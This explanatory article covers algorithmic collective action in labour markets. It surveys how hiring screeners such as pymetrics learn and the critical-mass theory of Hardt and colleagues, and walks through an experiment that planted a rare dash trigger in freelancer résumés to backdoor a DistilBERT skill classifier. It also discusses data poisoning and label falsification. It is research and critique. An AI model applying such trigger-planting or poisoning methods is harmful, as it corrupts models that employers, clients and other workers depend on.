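# Algorithmic collective action in labour markets: whether workers can coordinate to change what hiring algorithms learn

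## How hiring algorithms learn, and from whose data

In algorithmic collective action, a group of people coordinate changes to their own data or behaviour to alter what an algorithm learns or decides. In labour markets, the algorithms are mostly screening systems that score, rank or reject job applicants before, or instead of, a person reviewing them. Over 90% of US employers use such software to screen or rank applicants, according to a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture cited in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Many of these systems learn from data that workers supply, such as résumés, test results, ratings, and records of jobs taken or refused. This raises the question of whether workers can change the systems by changing that data together, how many workers it would take, and who would gain.

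One applicant acting alone almost certainly cannot change what a hiring algorithm learns. Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the records as a whole, and one odd record among tens of thousands barely shifts the fit. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) built the first formal model of algorithmic collective action. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, they make the same point about large platforms, where each person contributes an infinitesimal fraction of the data. An individual can still tailor an application to get past the finished model, but this helps one person once without changing the model. A group may do better if it supplies a large enough share of the data. How large that share can be depends on whose data the system learns from, and hiring systems often learn from people other than the applicants.

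### How pymetrics built a model

The best-documented case is pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for large employers by having them play short online games, and which another firm bought in August 2022. Two academic teams were given access to its internal material. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports a 2021 inspection of its source code. Pymetrics paid for that audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked at the company. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the company's records under an agreement that gave it no veto over their findings.

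To build a model for a client, such as a bank hiring analysts, pymetrics had employees already in that role play its games, and the client told pymetrics which of them did their jobs well. The games, which have no winners or losers, are derived from psychological experiments. They measure how much risk a player takes, how fast she processes information, how far she trusts others and whether she plans ahead. The software turned each person's play into numbers, called features, of which there were 64 in the code that Wilson and colleagues inspected. These features were the only information the model used about a person.

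The label is the outcome that the model learns to predict. Pymetrics gave the positive label to the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role (typically 50 to 100) and the negative label to the gameplay of random people from its own database, which held over 2 million players at the time of the audit. The model therefore learned how the client's chosen employees differed from players in general. A negative label did not mean that someone had done the job badly, since most of those players had presumably never done it, and some might have been good at it.

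At training time, when a model learns from labelled data, pymetrics first cleaned the data by dropping players who had missed more than two games, filling other gaps with the median value, and pulling extreme values back to a fixed limit. It then fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of points. Before release, it tested the candidate models on another set of players, typically more than 10,000, who had volunteered their sex and race. It discarded any model that passed one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, a threshold used as a rule of thumb in US guidelines on employment discrimination.

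Deployment time is when the finished model scores new cases. An applicant played the games and the model returned a score between 0 and 1. In the version that Bommasani and colleagues analyse, a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", though some clients preferred finer tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so hiring managers were unlikely to look at those the model did not recommend. The applicant's gameplay did not change the model that scored it. At most, it was added to the database, and pymetrics might later use it as a negative example for another client's model.

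### Who could have moved it

Employees and applicants were in very different positions in this design. If five of 50 employees had agreed to play in some unusual way, they would have made up 10% of the positive examples (5% if the client had supplied 100 people). That is a large share, given that well under 1% of a dataset was enough in the first experiments on algorithmic collective action. Their influence might not have matched their share, however, because the boundary that a support vector machine draws depends mainly on the examples closest to it. The limit on extreme values would also have reduced the effect of the most unusual play, and the fairness check might have ruled out the result.

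Each applicant supplied at most one profile to a pool of 2 million, and that profile counted only if pymetrics happened to draw it. To make up 10% of a random draw, applicants acting together would have had to supply about 10% of the pool, or some 200,000 profiles. They would have needed fewer if pymetrics drew from a narrower set of players, which it may have done, since Wilson and colleagues write that it meant the comparison group to resemble the likely applicants. A worse problem is that the applicants would have carried the wrong label. If thousands of them had paused for exactly three seconds before a certain move, the model would have learned to treat the pause as a mark of people it should not recommend. Their only useful tactic would have been to play like the employees, which would have shrunk the difference the model relied on.

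All of this is inference from the design, and neither research team reports that any employees or applicants tried it. It is also unclear what employees would have gained, since they already had the job and the effects would have fallen on later applicants. Some might have wanted to make hiring fairer. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found that in 82 of the 772 with enough data, Black applicants were recommended at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, by a margin too large for chance. pymetrics had tested its models for this kind of gap before release, and when all positions are pooled, the gap stays within the four-fifths limit.

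The employer had more influence than either group of workers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the employer shaped the classifier mainly by choosing which employees served as positive examples. An employer that distrusted five players could have left them out. If no model passed the tests for both accuracy and fairness, pymetrics could work out new criteria with the employer for choosing the employees.

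In most hiring systems, employers assign the labels, such as "hired", "promoted" and "high performer". Workers have some control over the features because they write their own résumés and play the assessment games themselves. Hardt and colleagues make the same distinction more generally, noting that altering features often takes almost no effort, whereas changing a label may be hard, costly or impossible. A freelancer who lists her own skills on a platform has more control than someone applying to a bank, because she also writes the label.

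### One vendor, many employers

If a group did manage to change a model, the reach of that change would depend largely on how many employers use the model. Hiring seems prone to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Researchers can study this more closely in the records from pymetrics, which track the same person across employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

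Bommasani and colleagues used them to ask how often a person gets turned down everywhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. Some people will fail four times out of four by bad luck, so the authors worked out how often this would happen if each position had decided independently, at its own usual rate of rejection. The observed rate was higher for every number of applications. A rough sum gives an idea of the gap. If every application had carried an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% of people would have failed four times out of four, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 would have failed ten times out of ten. (Positions differ in how many people they reject, which the authors' own baseline takes into account and this sum does not.)

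The 4% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure. It represents about 20 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, while the 10% figure is based on nearly 36,000 applicants. The data also included no measure of how good the applicants were, so they cannot show whether people whom the models rejected everywhere would have done those jobs well.

The researchers tested in two ways whether the vendor was responsible for the pattern. First, they compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and co-authors had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms that did not depend on a single vendor. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because similar invented résumés had to be treated as if they came from one person, and because the jobs were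 all entry-level. Second, in a simulation, pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the simulation was restricted to positions that each applicant might plausibly have tried, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

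For workers who want to change a model, a shared vendor helps less than one might expect. At pymetrics, only 42 models served more than one company, linking 142 pairs of employers, and a change to one of those would have reached several employers at once. The other models each served a single client, so five employees who shifted the model at one bank would not have changed the model at another. Nearly all the models shared the same twelve core games and database of comparison profiles. A change to the database would have reached almost every client, but each worker had next to no influence over it because their share of the data was smallest there.

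At deployment time, one session can more easily affect many hiring decisions. pymetrics stored an applicant's features and reused them for any further application within 330 days. A single session of its games would therefore have counted towards every position she applied for in that time, whether she had learned to play more favourably or had played badly because she was tired.

### Systems that learn from someone else, or do not learn

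Pymetrics was not unusual in learning from a client's own workforce. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Manish Raghavan and three co-authors looked at 18 vendors of algorithmic pre-employment assessments and found that eight built them from data on the client's past and current employees. The count is several years old and covers vendors, some of them tiny, so it gives little idea of how many applicants these systems assessed.

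A system that is retrained on past hires every year or so is the natural target for workers who want to change a hiring model, because this year's successful applicants become part of next year's data. Unsuccessful applicants may also be included, labelled "not hired".

A developer trains a general language model on a vast body of text, and an employer then uses it to compare résumés with a job description without retraining it on either. The model does not learn from the employer's past hires, and the applicant has no label to influence. Changes to her résumé can affect how the model assesses that résumé, which is why results on language-model screening concern the finished model and not its training. Wording that works for one applicant should also work for others until the employer changes the model or its instructions.

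Some platforms assign work by a fixed matching rule, such as offering each trip to the nearest free driver. In *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems contrast these with platforms that use a learned predictor. They find that labour oversupply (more available workers than orders) arises easily under a matching rule, and that workers then have little or no leverage. This is because an order that one driver declines goes to another who is waiting. A matching rule has no training set that a small group could influence, so a campaign such as #DeclineNow, in which DoorDash couriers turned down low-paying orders together, depends on how many workers hold out.

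### What the employer never finds out

Systems that do retrain have no data on how candidates who were not hired would have performed. As a last step, pymetrics studied how the candidates its clients had hired went on to perform. If the model had rejected someone who would have excelled, there would be no record of the mistake, and retraining on the client's records could not correct it.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a general framework for models that influence the data they later learn from. A model is "performatively stable" if, of all the models a firm could choose, it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produced. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so the firm sees no reason to change it. The model may still be a poor one, because a different model might have led to different data and fewer errors if the firm had used it.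 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber. Their theory does not specifically address missing records, but it fits screening well, because a firm whose model rejects a certain kind of applicant doesn't collect the data that could show those rejections were mistaken.

Rejected applicants cannot prove a model wrong by doing good work elsewhere, since the employer that rejected them never sees it. A group that gets its members past the screen does create new records, including records of how well they perform. Retraining on those records can confirm the change the group brought about if its members do the job well, or undo it if they do the job badly and the employer marks them accordingly.

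### From data strikes to collective action

The idea of using one's data as leverage came from research on consumers. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated users of a film recommender deleting their ratings. In a dataset with 6,040 users, a strike by 30% of them removed about half of personalisation's improvement over ranking films by their average rating. In a dataset with twenty times as many ratings, a strike by the same share removed 37% of it.

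Most of that 37% came from the strikers themselves, who got generic recommendations because the system no longer had their data. The effect on other users, which came through the trained model, was much smaller. They lost 25.4% of the benefit in the small dataset and only 4.2% in the large one, where the remaining ratings contained much the same patterns as the deleted ones. These results make strikes by job applicants look unpromising. A film fan who withholds her ratings can still watch films, but an applicant who withholds her data from a screening system has in effect not applied. She gives up her chance of the job for an effect on the model that shrinks as the dataset grows.

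*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) then widened the idea to "data leverage", the power that people have because a company's technology depends on data they generate. Besides strikes, it discusses giving one's data to a competitor and "data poisoning", which means feeding a system data meant to make it perform badly. Poisoning is the option that small groups can hope to use. A small strike has a small effect, but the paper cites experiments in which poisoned data amounting to less than 1% of the training set, or 3% in another case, noticeably changed how a classifier behaved. The paper also notes that poisoning is deceptive, may be illegal, and can make the service worse for other users. If the company finds and deletes the bad records, the effect is only that of a small strike.

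Hardt and colleagues kept the interest in small groups but dropped the aim of doing damage. The people in their model want the classifier to reach a conclusion that suits them, and may be content for it to work normally otherwise. This aim makes more sense for job seekers, since few of them gain anything from an employer who hires badly.

Either way, people have to act together, a problem much older than machine learning. Collective action means that members of a group act jointly for a shared end. The organisers of the Algorithmic Collective Action workshop, a meeting of researchers in the field, trace its study back to the economist Mancur Olson's work of 1965. The standing obstacle is free riding: people who will benefit from a campaign whether or not they join it have a reason to leave the effort and risk to others, and if enough of them do so, there is no campaign. This problem is likely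 when people try to change a shared model. If a group teaches a screening system to favour some feature, everybody with that feature gains, including those who took no risk. In the pymetrics design, employees would have taken all the risk and later applicants would have received all the benefit. Applicants also compete with each other. When there is one vacancy, a trick that everybody knows helps each of them very little, so the members of the group have a reason to keep it to themselves.

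Workers can act together to influence hiring in three ways. They can pool information, for example on what clients pay or what a system appears to reward. This doesn't change the model, so it needs no access to training data and can help even a handful of people. They can also alter training data together so that the next version of the model learns something different. This works only if the employer or vendor trains on data that the group supplies, and the group supplies a large enough share of it. Finally, they can coordinate once the model is in use, by presenting their applications in the same way or refusing the same offers. This changes the system's decisions but not what it has learned. None of these methods requires the employer's consent, but changing the labels usually does, so workers have to bargain for that.

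## The freelancer résumé experiment: a small group plants a signal

The first experiments on changing what a model learns from résumés used data from freelancers, who have more control over their own labels than people applying to a bank. Hardt and colleagues took nearly 30,000 résumés, altered a small share of them, and tested what a skill-tagging model learned across more than 2,000 training runs. When they changed both the text and the label, altering fewer than 125 of 25,000 résumés was enough to make the model give their chosen label to almost any résumé with the same change to its text. When they changed only the text, they needed several times as many résumés and got a weaker effect. Most job applicants control only the text, so the second result is more relevant to hiring.

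### What the firm trains on

In the model behind the experiment, each person supplies one record to a firm. The record has features x (here, the text of a résumé) and a label y (here, a skill). P0 is the distribution of records when nobody interferes. A share α of the people form a collective and alter their records by an agreed rule, and P* is the distribution of what they hand in. The firm trains on everything together, which is the mixture

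P = αP* + (1 − α)P0.

If α is 0.01, one training record in a hundred comes from the collective.

The collective wants to plant a signal. Its members add a rare, harmless mark to their résumés, such as an odd bit of formatting, and hope the model will learn to link the mark with a target label y*. Write g(x) for the résumé x with the mark added, and f for the finished model. Success is then

S(α) = Pr{f(g(x)) = y*}, with x drawn from P0.

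S is the probability that the model gives the target label to a résumé picked at random from the whole population, including non-members, after the mark is added. The critical mass is the smallest α at which S reaches a chosen level.

How large that is depends partly on how rare the mark is and on the labels of the ordinary résumés that already have it. Hardt and colleagues write ξ for the share of ordinary résumés with the mark. The suboptimality gap, Δ, is the most by which the target label is less common than the most common label among those marked résumés. If the target label is already the most common, Δ is 0, and if such a résumé never has the target label and always has the same other one, Δ is 1. The last quantity, ε, measures the model's error and is easiest to leave at zero at first.

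### How many people it takes

Suppose a platform has 100,000 résumés, of which 1,000 belong to the collective (α = 1%). All the members add the mark and give themselves the target label. Among the other 99,000 people, one in a thousand has the mark by chance (ξ = 0.001), which makes 99. In the worst case for the collective, all 99 have some other label (Δ = 1).

An error-free classifier gives each kind of résumé the label that is most common for that kind in the training data. If it used only the mark, the target label would outnumber the others by 1,000 to 99. But it also uses the rest of the text, so it picks the most common label separately for marked résumés that read like a web developer's, those that read like a project manager's, and so on. The 99 outsiders do the most damage if they are concentrated in a few of these kinds, where they can match the members one for one, but even then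 they cancel out at most 99 of the 1,000 members. Because the members were a fair sample of the population, the mark must work for at least 90.1% of people.

The general proof follows the same route. In the mixture, a marked résumé x appears with the target label with weight αP*(x) + (1 − α)P0(y*|x)P0(x), and with a rival label y with weight (1 − α)P0(y|x)P0(x). The target label is sure to win if

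αP*(x) > (1 − α)ΔP0(x).

Divide both sides by αP*(x). The mark can fail only where the ratio (1 − α)ΔP0(x) / αP*(x) is 1 or more. A quantity that is never negative can't be 1 or more in a larger share of cases than its own average, so the average of this ratio over the collective's résumés is a ceiling on the failure rate. Averaging P0(x)/P*(x) over those résumés leaves the total weight of marked résumés in the ordinary population, which is at most ξ. Hence

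S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δξ.

Solving for α gives the critical mass for a target success S*:

α* ≤ Δξ / (1 − S* + Δξ).

With Δ = 1, ξ = 0.001 and a target of 90%, this comes to 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. A target of 99% would raise it to about 9%. If the mark were ten times rarer, the result for a 90% target would fall to about 0.1%. These are worst-case guarantees, so a smaller group may do just as well. If the 99 outsiders in the example were spread evenly over all kinds of résumé, the 1,000 members would outnumber them everywhere.

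Real models make errors. ε is a limit on how far the model's predictions may depart from the true proportions of labels. At 0 the classifier is ideal, and at 0.5 the limit is so loose that every classifier meets it. In the paper as published in 2023, Hardt and colleagues treated error as a fixed penalty:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δξ − ε/(1 − ε).

Etienne Gauthier then found a mistake in the analysis, and in August 2024 Hardt and colleagues replaced the bound with

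S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] · ξ.

The published and corrected formulas agree when ε is zero, so the 1% example stands. But with ε = 0.1, the published formula cannot guarantee 90% success, however large the group, because the error penalty alone is 11 percentage points. In the corrected formula, the error multiplies ξ, so it lowers the guaranteed success rate only slightly if the mark is rare enough. With this formula, an ε of 0.1 raises the critical mass in the example from 1% to about 1.2%, and an ε of 0.4 raises it to about 5%.

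After the correction, ε applies to each marked résumé rather than to the data as a whole. A model can tag ordinary résumés very well and still do poorly on a few unusual ones, so high overall accuracy doesn't prove that ε is small for the marked résumés, where the collective needs it to be.

### When workers can change only the text

Workers often cannot change their labels, so Hardt and colleagues also analyse a second strategy, in which members who already have the target label add the mark and the rest leave their records alone.

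The bound for this strategy needs one more quantity, p, the smallest chance that any kind of résumé has the target label when nobody interferes. For an error-free model,

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ.

With ξ still at 0.001 and the target at 90%, the critical mass is again about 1% if every kind of résumé has at least an even chance of the target label. It rises to 9% if p is 0.1 and to 99% if p is 0.01, which leaves the strategy with effectively no guarantee.

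Part of the reason is that fewer members can act. If a tenth of people have the target label, about nine in ten members of a randomly drawn collective can do nothing. The other part is which résumés carry the mark. If the target is "database administrator", only database administrators add the mark, so it appears mostly in résumés that already read like a database administrator's. The model gets few or no examples of the mark in a résumé that reads like a project manager's, where the rest of the text is strong evidence for another label. Changing the label avoids this problem, because a project manager can then supply the missing example.

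Model error also does more harm here. The corrected bound holds only if (1 − ε)p is larger than ε. If ε is 0.1, p must be above 0.11, or there is no guarantee however many people join. Hardt and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by excluding the few kinds of résumé that almost never have the target label. The bound then applies to the remaining résumés with a larger p, but it guarantees nothing for the excluded ones.

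### The experiment

Hardt and colleagues used a dataset of 29,783 résumés, which they describe as coming from freelancers on a major gig platform. They trained a model on 25,000 of the résumés to predict which of ten IT skills each one should have, and tested it on the other 4,783. A résumé could have several skills.

The ten labels, loosely called skills, are job titles. *Multi-class Resume Classification Framework for Skill Extraction* (Karmakar, 2023) lists them, including front-end developer, Java developer and security analyst. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, who built the dataset, define high-level skills in *Approche hiérarchique d’extraction des compétences dans les CV en format PDF* (2019) as those a candidate uses to sum up her own CV, such as "software engineer". The labels came from the opening words of each résumé, so Hardt and colleagues cut the first 20 words from every one to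 keep the labels out of the text given to the model.

The researchers took DistilBERT, a small 2019 language model already trained on general text, and trained it further with five passes over the résumés. With no planted signal, its label-by-label accuracy was about 97%. Of the labels it assigned, 93.8% were correct, and it found 88.9% of the labels it should have assigned. Two larger models from the same family, both versions of RoBERTa, were no more accurate.

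Hardt and colleagues marked résumés by inserting a small dash after every 20 words. They chose the dash from the thousands of entries in DistilBERT's 30,522-entry vocabulary that never occur in these résumés. They altered a random share of the training résumés, trained the model, and put the dash into every test résumé. They then counted how often the target label was among the predicted labels and, as a stricter measure, how often it was the model's top prediction. The targets were database administrator (11% of résumés), web developer (23%) and software developer (50%).

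When the group changed both the text and the label of its résumés, the model consistently assigned the target label even when those résumés made up well below 0.5% of the training data. This held on both measures and for all three targets. Half a percent is 125 résumés, and Hardt and colleagues put the number needed at under 100.

When only the text was changed, the target label reliably appeared among the predictions once about 10% of the résumés that already had that label contained the dash. That is roughly 275 people for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. Hardt and colleagues' figure of "a few hundred resumes" fits database administrators well but is far too low for software developers. The group would also have to recruit people who already have the target label. If people joined at random from the whole platform, 2,500 would have to sign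 up to produce 275 database administrators with a dash.

Results were worse on the stricter measure, which counts only cases where the target label is the top prediction. Changing the text did not reliably achieve this, even with up to 40% of the target class marked. How serious this failure is depends on how a platform uses the tags. Appearing anywhere in the list is enough if a client filters for everybody tagged "web developer", but probably not if the platform ranks freelancers by their strongest skill.

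### What made the mark easier to plant

Hardt and colleagues suspected that the top prediction was hard to control because p was too small, meaning that some résumés were so strongly associated with another label that the dash couldn't override it. To test this, they replaced up to 30% of the training labels with random ones, so that every kind of résumé had some chance of having the target label. Even a small amount of randomness made the text-only strategy much better at controlling the top prediction.

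They conclude that a planted mark competes with the strongest other evidence about the label, so collectives should do best where the data hold many weak clues and no strong one. Hiring data may well be like that, since managers' ratings of staff are noisy and résumés predict them poorly. But random noise in the labels helps a collective. A manager who consistently underrates one kind of worker produces labels that a model can predict quite well, and the experiment doesn't test that case.

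Training length mattered too. The model picked up the mark less well after one pass over the data than after five, under both strategies. A firm that trains its model less thoroughly is therefore harder to influence, though it also gets a worse model. Where the dash went made little difference. Spacing it every 10 words or every 50 gave much the same result, as one would expect if rarity is what counts, because a symbol that no one else uses is equally rare at any spacing. (The same rarity would make the dash easy to find for a firm that went looking for it.)

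Hardt and colleagues see a "striking correspondence" between theory and experiment. The two agree that rarer marks, better-trained models and less certain labels all help the collective, but they differ on how large the collective must be. Nobody else in the dataset used the dash, so ξ was effectively zero. At that value, the bound for changing both text and label predicts full success for a group of any size, but in practice success took dozens of résumés. The theory assumes that the firm knows the whole distribution of records, whereas a real model learns from a limited number of examples. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) addresses the problem of limited data.

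### Aims that need more people

A small group can plant an artificial mark because almost nobody else has it. The same bound applies when members try to help a disadvantaged group by submitting records that look like that group's and have a good label. The "mark" is then the ordinary résumé of someone in the group, and ξ is the group's share of the population. If the group makes up 5% of people and Δ is 1, the critical mass for 90% success is a third of the population. If the group's résumés trail by only 20 points (Δ = 0.2), the critical mass falls to 9%. Both figures are far above the fraction of a percent that was enough for the dash. Erasure, which means making a model ignore a feature, has its own bound, which depends on how much that feature adds to the rest of the record.

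A group might also want to move the whole model, for instance to make it give less weight to unbroken employment. Hardt and colleagues work this out for models whose training error is convex, meaning shaped like a bowl, so that training slides down to a single lowest point. Each record exerts a pull on the model as it settles. To hold the model at a chosen target, the collective has to balance the pull of everybody else's data, and the share it needs is at most

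A / (A + B),

where A is the average pull of ordinary records away from the target, and B is the average pull that the collective's altered records can exert the other way. If the two are equally strong, the collective needs half the population. If its records pull three times as hard, it needs a quarter, and to get down to 1% they would have to pull 99 times as hard.

The support vector machine that pymetrics used belongs to this convex family, and the company's limit on extreme values would have restricted how large B could get. So five of 50 employees might have taught the model to respond to a quirk in how they played, but they would have found it much harder to change how it scored applicants in general. Targets close to what the firm would have chosen anyway are easier to reach, because A is then small.

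### Who would join

Knowing that 100 people would be enough doesn't produce 100 people. Hardt and colleagues adapt an economic model of participation that goes back to Mancur Olson. Joining costs each member c, which might be a fee, time or some risk. A member of a collective of size α gets a benefit S(α). A person who stays out gets part of the benefit anyway, γS(α), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easy it is to free ride. One person's choice barely affects α, so she compares S(α) − c with γS(α) and joins if

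S(α) > c / (1 − γ).

If joining reduces a member's benefit by c = 0.1 and a free rider gets a fraction γ = 0.8 of the benefit, joining is better than free riding once success, S, exceeds 0.5. At S = 0.3, a member gets 0.2 and a free rider gets 0.24, while at S = 0.8 the member gets 0.7 and the free rider gets 0.64. Above the threshold, everyone has a reason to join, and the collective sustains itself.

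Below the threshold, someone has to cover the gap between what joining costs a person and what that person gains. In the earlier example, with ξ = 0.001 and Δ = 1, success of 0.5 takes about 0.2% of the population, or 50 people on a platform of 25,000. If full success were worth $100 to each person and joining cost $10, a union could start the campaign by paying 50 people at most $10 each, for a total of at most $500, which looks inexpensive.

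But the calculation is very sensitive to γ. At γ = 0.9 the threshold rises to 1, so joining never leaves a worker better off than staying out, even when the mark works every time. A planted mark probably has a γ close to that, since the dash works in anybody's résumé once the model has learned it. Keeping the mark secret would lower γ for outsiders, but the group has to tell the people it is trying to recruit, and they can wait for others to plant it.

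Hardt and colleagues call their own derivation simplistic. It also leaves out the competition between members for the same few jobs.

### From skill tags to hiring decisions

Nobody's employment was at stake in the experiment. The researchers altered the records themselves, so freelancers didn't have to find each other, agree on a dash and trust one another to use it. The altered résumés were also a random sample, unlike those from a real campaign among friends or in one city. If all the members were web developers, the dash would appear mainly in web developers' résumés in the training data, and it might not work in anyone else's.

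A predicted tag also doesn't guarantee a job. In their survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the theorem covers predictions but not outcomes such as pay. They write a person's revenue on a platform as what her offering would earn anyway, plus random noise, plus an amount β if the platform's model favours her. If β is close to zero, a group can control the model completely and earn almost nothing from it. The experiment had no clients or earnings, so it can't be used to estimate β. β could be negative for a project manager whom the platform starts recommending for database work.

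The labels are the largest obstacle. Someone applying to an employer cannot write "hired" on her own record, but freelancers in this dataset had in effect written their own labels in the first line of their résumés, which makes the stronger strategy conceivable. Even so, most members would have to describe themselves as something they are not until the platform retrained.

Changing only the text works if members know their labels in advance. A web developer knows her occupation when she adds the dash, but an applicant doesn't know whether the employer will hire her. Suppose an employer hires 5% of applicants and later retrains its model on the results. If 1,000 applicants add a dash and are hired at the usual rate, the new training data will contain 50 résumés with a dash labelled "hired" and 950 labelled "not hired". That is the same proportion as among everyone else, so the dash wouldn't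 help the model predict who gets hired. The strategy would work only for people who can alter their records after the decision, such as employees who update an internal profile that the firm uses to train its next model. Hardt and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from how they define the strategy.

How the result scales is also uncertain. To influence an employer's or platform's model trained on 3 million records, workers would need to alter 15,000 of them if success depends on the share altered, but perhaps only a hundred or so if it depends on the number. Hardt and colleagues cite theoretical work by Manoj and Blum in which a fixed number of altered records is enough if the model has enough capacity to memorise them. Their own experiment used one dataset of one size, so it can't show whether the share or the number matters.

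DistilBERT was already small and old by 2023 standards. Better training helped the collective in this experiment, so a newer model that an employer retrains on its own records might learn a rare mark more easily, but that is a guess.

### Whether it is an attack

The method is technically similar to what security researchers call a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". They argue that the firm and the workers want different things from the same model, and that workers who share data and coordinate are legitimately pursuing their own interests, much as the firm does when it trains the model.

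The argument is more convincing when freelancers only mark accurate résumés than when they also list false skills. A web developer who puts dashes in an accurate résumé has told the platform nothing false, and it is hard to see whom she has wronged. A project manager who lists herself as a database administrator has given false information, and clients looking for a database administrator may waste time or money on her. With either strategy, once the mark works, the model will also give the tag to people without the skill, and other freelancers who do have it will face more competition for the same clients. Good intentions towards the platform don't help those freelancers. Marking only accurate résumés is easier to defend, but it needed up to ten times as many people and could not reliably control the top prediction.

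## When workers know little or the firm trains differently

The 1% critical mass in the earlier example depends on the organisers knowing how common their mark is and which labels it already goes with, and on the firm's model being close to ideal. A real group has only its members' records and perhaps a guess at how the firm trains. If it plans from those records, it has to recruit more people than the action needs, to be safe. The firm's training method can raise or lower the number needed, and a method that protects workers' privacy raises it.

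### Estimating the chances from pooled records

Altering data can be risky, so people will want to know their chances of success before they do it. To estimate those chances, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, by Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael Jordan, has members of a collective pool their unaltered records and treat them as a sample of the whole population's.

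Suppose n members belong to a population of N people whose records the firm trains on. A marked record can take various forms, depending on what else is in it, and the group needs two numbers for each form. The first, a, is the share of the group's records that would take this form once everyone had made the change, which members can find by making the change on a copy. The second, Δ, is the lead of the strongest rival label over the target label among unaltered records of that form. (Here Δ is a share of all records, whereas the original bound used a share of the marked ones.)

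Both numbers are estimates, so the group has to allow for sampling error. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin R(n) that shrinks with the square root of n. For an error-free model, the group can count on winning a form if

(n/N) · (a − 2R(n)) > ((N − n)/N) · (Δ + 2R(n) + 2R(N − n)).

The left side is the group's weight behind the target label, minus a margin for sampling error. The right side is the rival label's lead among everyone else, plus a margin for sampling error. The guaranteed success is the share of the group's altered records whose form passes this test, minus two further margins for error. The group chooses the confidence level, and the authors used 95%. Because each form either passes or fails, the guarantee rises in steps as the group grows.

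The test used 3 million artificial car records, each with 18 features and a rating from Excellent to Poor. The members changed their records to describe one particular diesel SUV, leaving only the country of manufacture unchanged, and rated it Poor. On a platform with a million users, about 10% of them would have to take part according to the formula, but just under 5% was enough in practice.

Nearly 7% of the ordinary records already fitted the description, so the mark was much more common than the dash in the résumé experiment. The dataset's counts also help to explain why the formula required twice as many people as necessary. For one of the five countries, Excellent leads Poor by 16,939 records, or 0.56% of the total. If about 14% of members' cars come from that country, the group overcomes this lead when it makes up roughly 4% of the platform. But with 100,000 members, R(n) is still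 about 0.6 percentage points, and the right side of the test includes it twice, so the allowance for sampling error is about double the lead. When the target was Excellent, already the most common rating for that SUV, the action succeeded with no members at all, but the formula still could not guarantee success for a small group.

This is discouraging for groups as small as the one in the résumé experiment. With 25,000 résumés, ten labels and a dash that nobody else uses, the formula gives no guarantee until about 2,350 people join, even if all résumés with a dash count as a single form. Fewer than 125 were enough in the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues point out that Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events and that a sharper one could replace it, which would help here. The method also has a harder problem, because it needs a limited list of possible forms and almost every full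 résumé is different, so it suits a skills checklist better than free text.

For a given percentage of users, the guarantee improves as the platform grows, meaning the group can better predict the result. The paper concludes that large platforms are more exposed, but the group still has to recruit the same percentage of users, which is a lot of people on a large platform.

The method also covers members who cannot change their labels. Those with the target label add the mark, as in the original text-only strategy. Gauthier and colleagues also have the other members make sure their records do not carry it, which keeps counterexamples out of the training data. Getting the algorithm to associate the mark with Poor or Average still required a majority of the platform's users.

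A group may do better with a more modest aim. In a strategy called unplanting, members only want the model to stop giving a certain label and do not mind which one replaces it. Freelancers might want this if a platform tagged everyone with a career break as inactive. The easiest replacement is the label already in second place, because it needs the smallest gain to overtake the first. In the car data, the group used 2,000 members' records to identify this label, which was Good for four countries and Poor for the fifth. About 3% of users was then enough to stop the model from predicting Excellent, although the formula again gave a figure of about 10%.

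All these figures assume that the group knows N, the size of the training set, and that its members are typical of the population. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of a polling institute, which usually publishes how many people it surveyed, but an employer has no such reason to publish the size of its training set. They also concede that members may not be typical, since people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them. A campaign by rejected applicants would have the same problem. Their pooled data would contain hardly any records labelled "hired", so they would misjudge which labels already went with their mark. Members must also carry out the change correctly, and mistakes in the labels do the most damage, according to *Sync or Sink* (2025). Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) show in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*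 that when other groups are active too, a group can still compute a guarantee from partial knowledge of their plans.

### When the firm gives some records more weight

Even a group that knew the data perfectly could misjudge its strength, because some firms do not weight all records equally. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can leave large errors for a small minority. To avoid this, a firm may use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to do as well as possible on the part of the population where it does worst. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that these methods can give a small collective the extra weight meant for a neglected minority.

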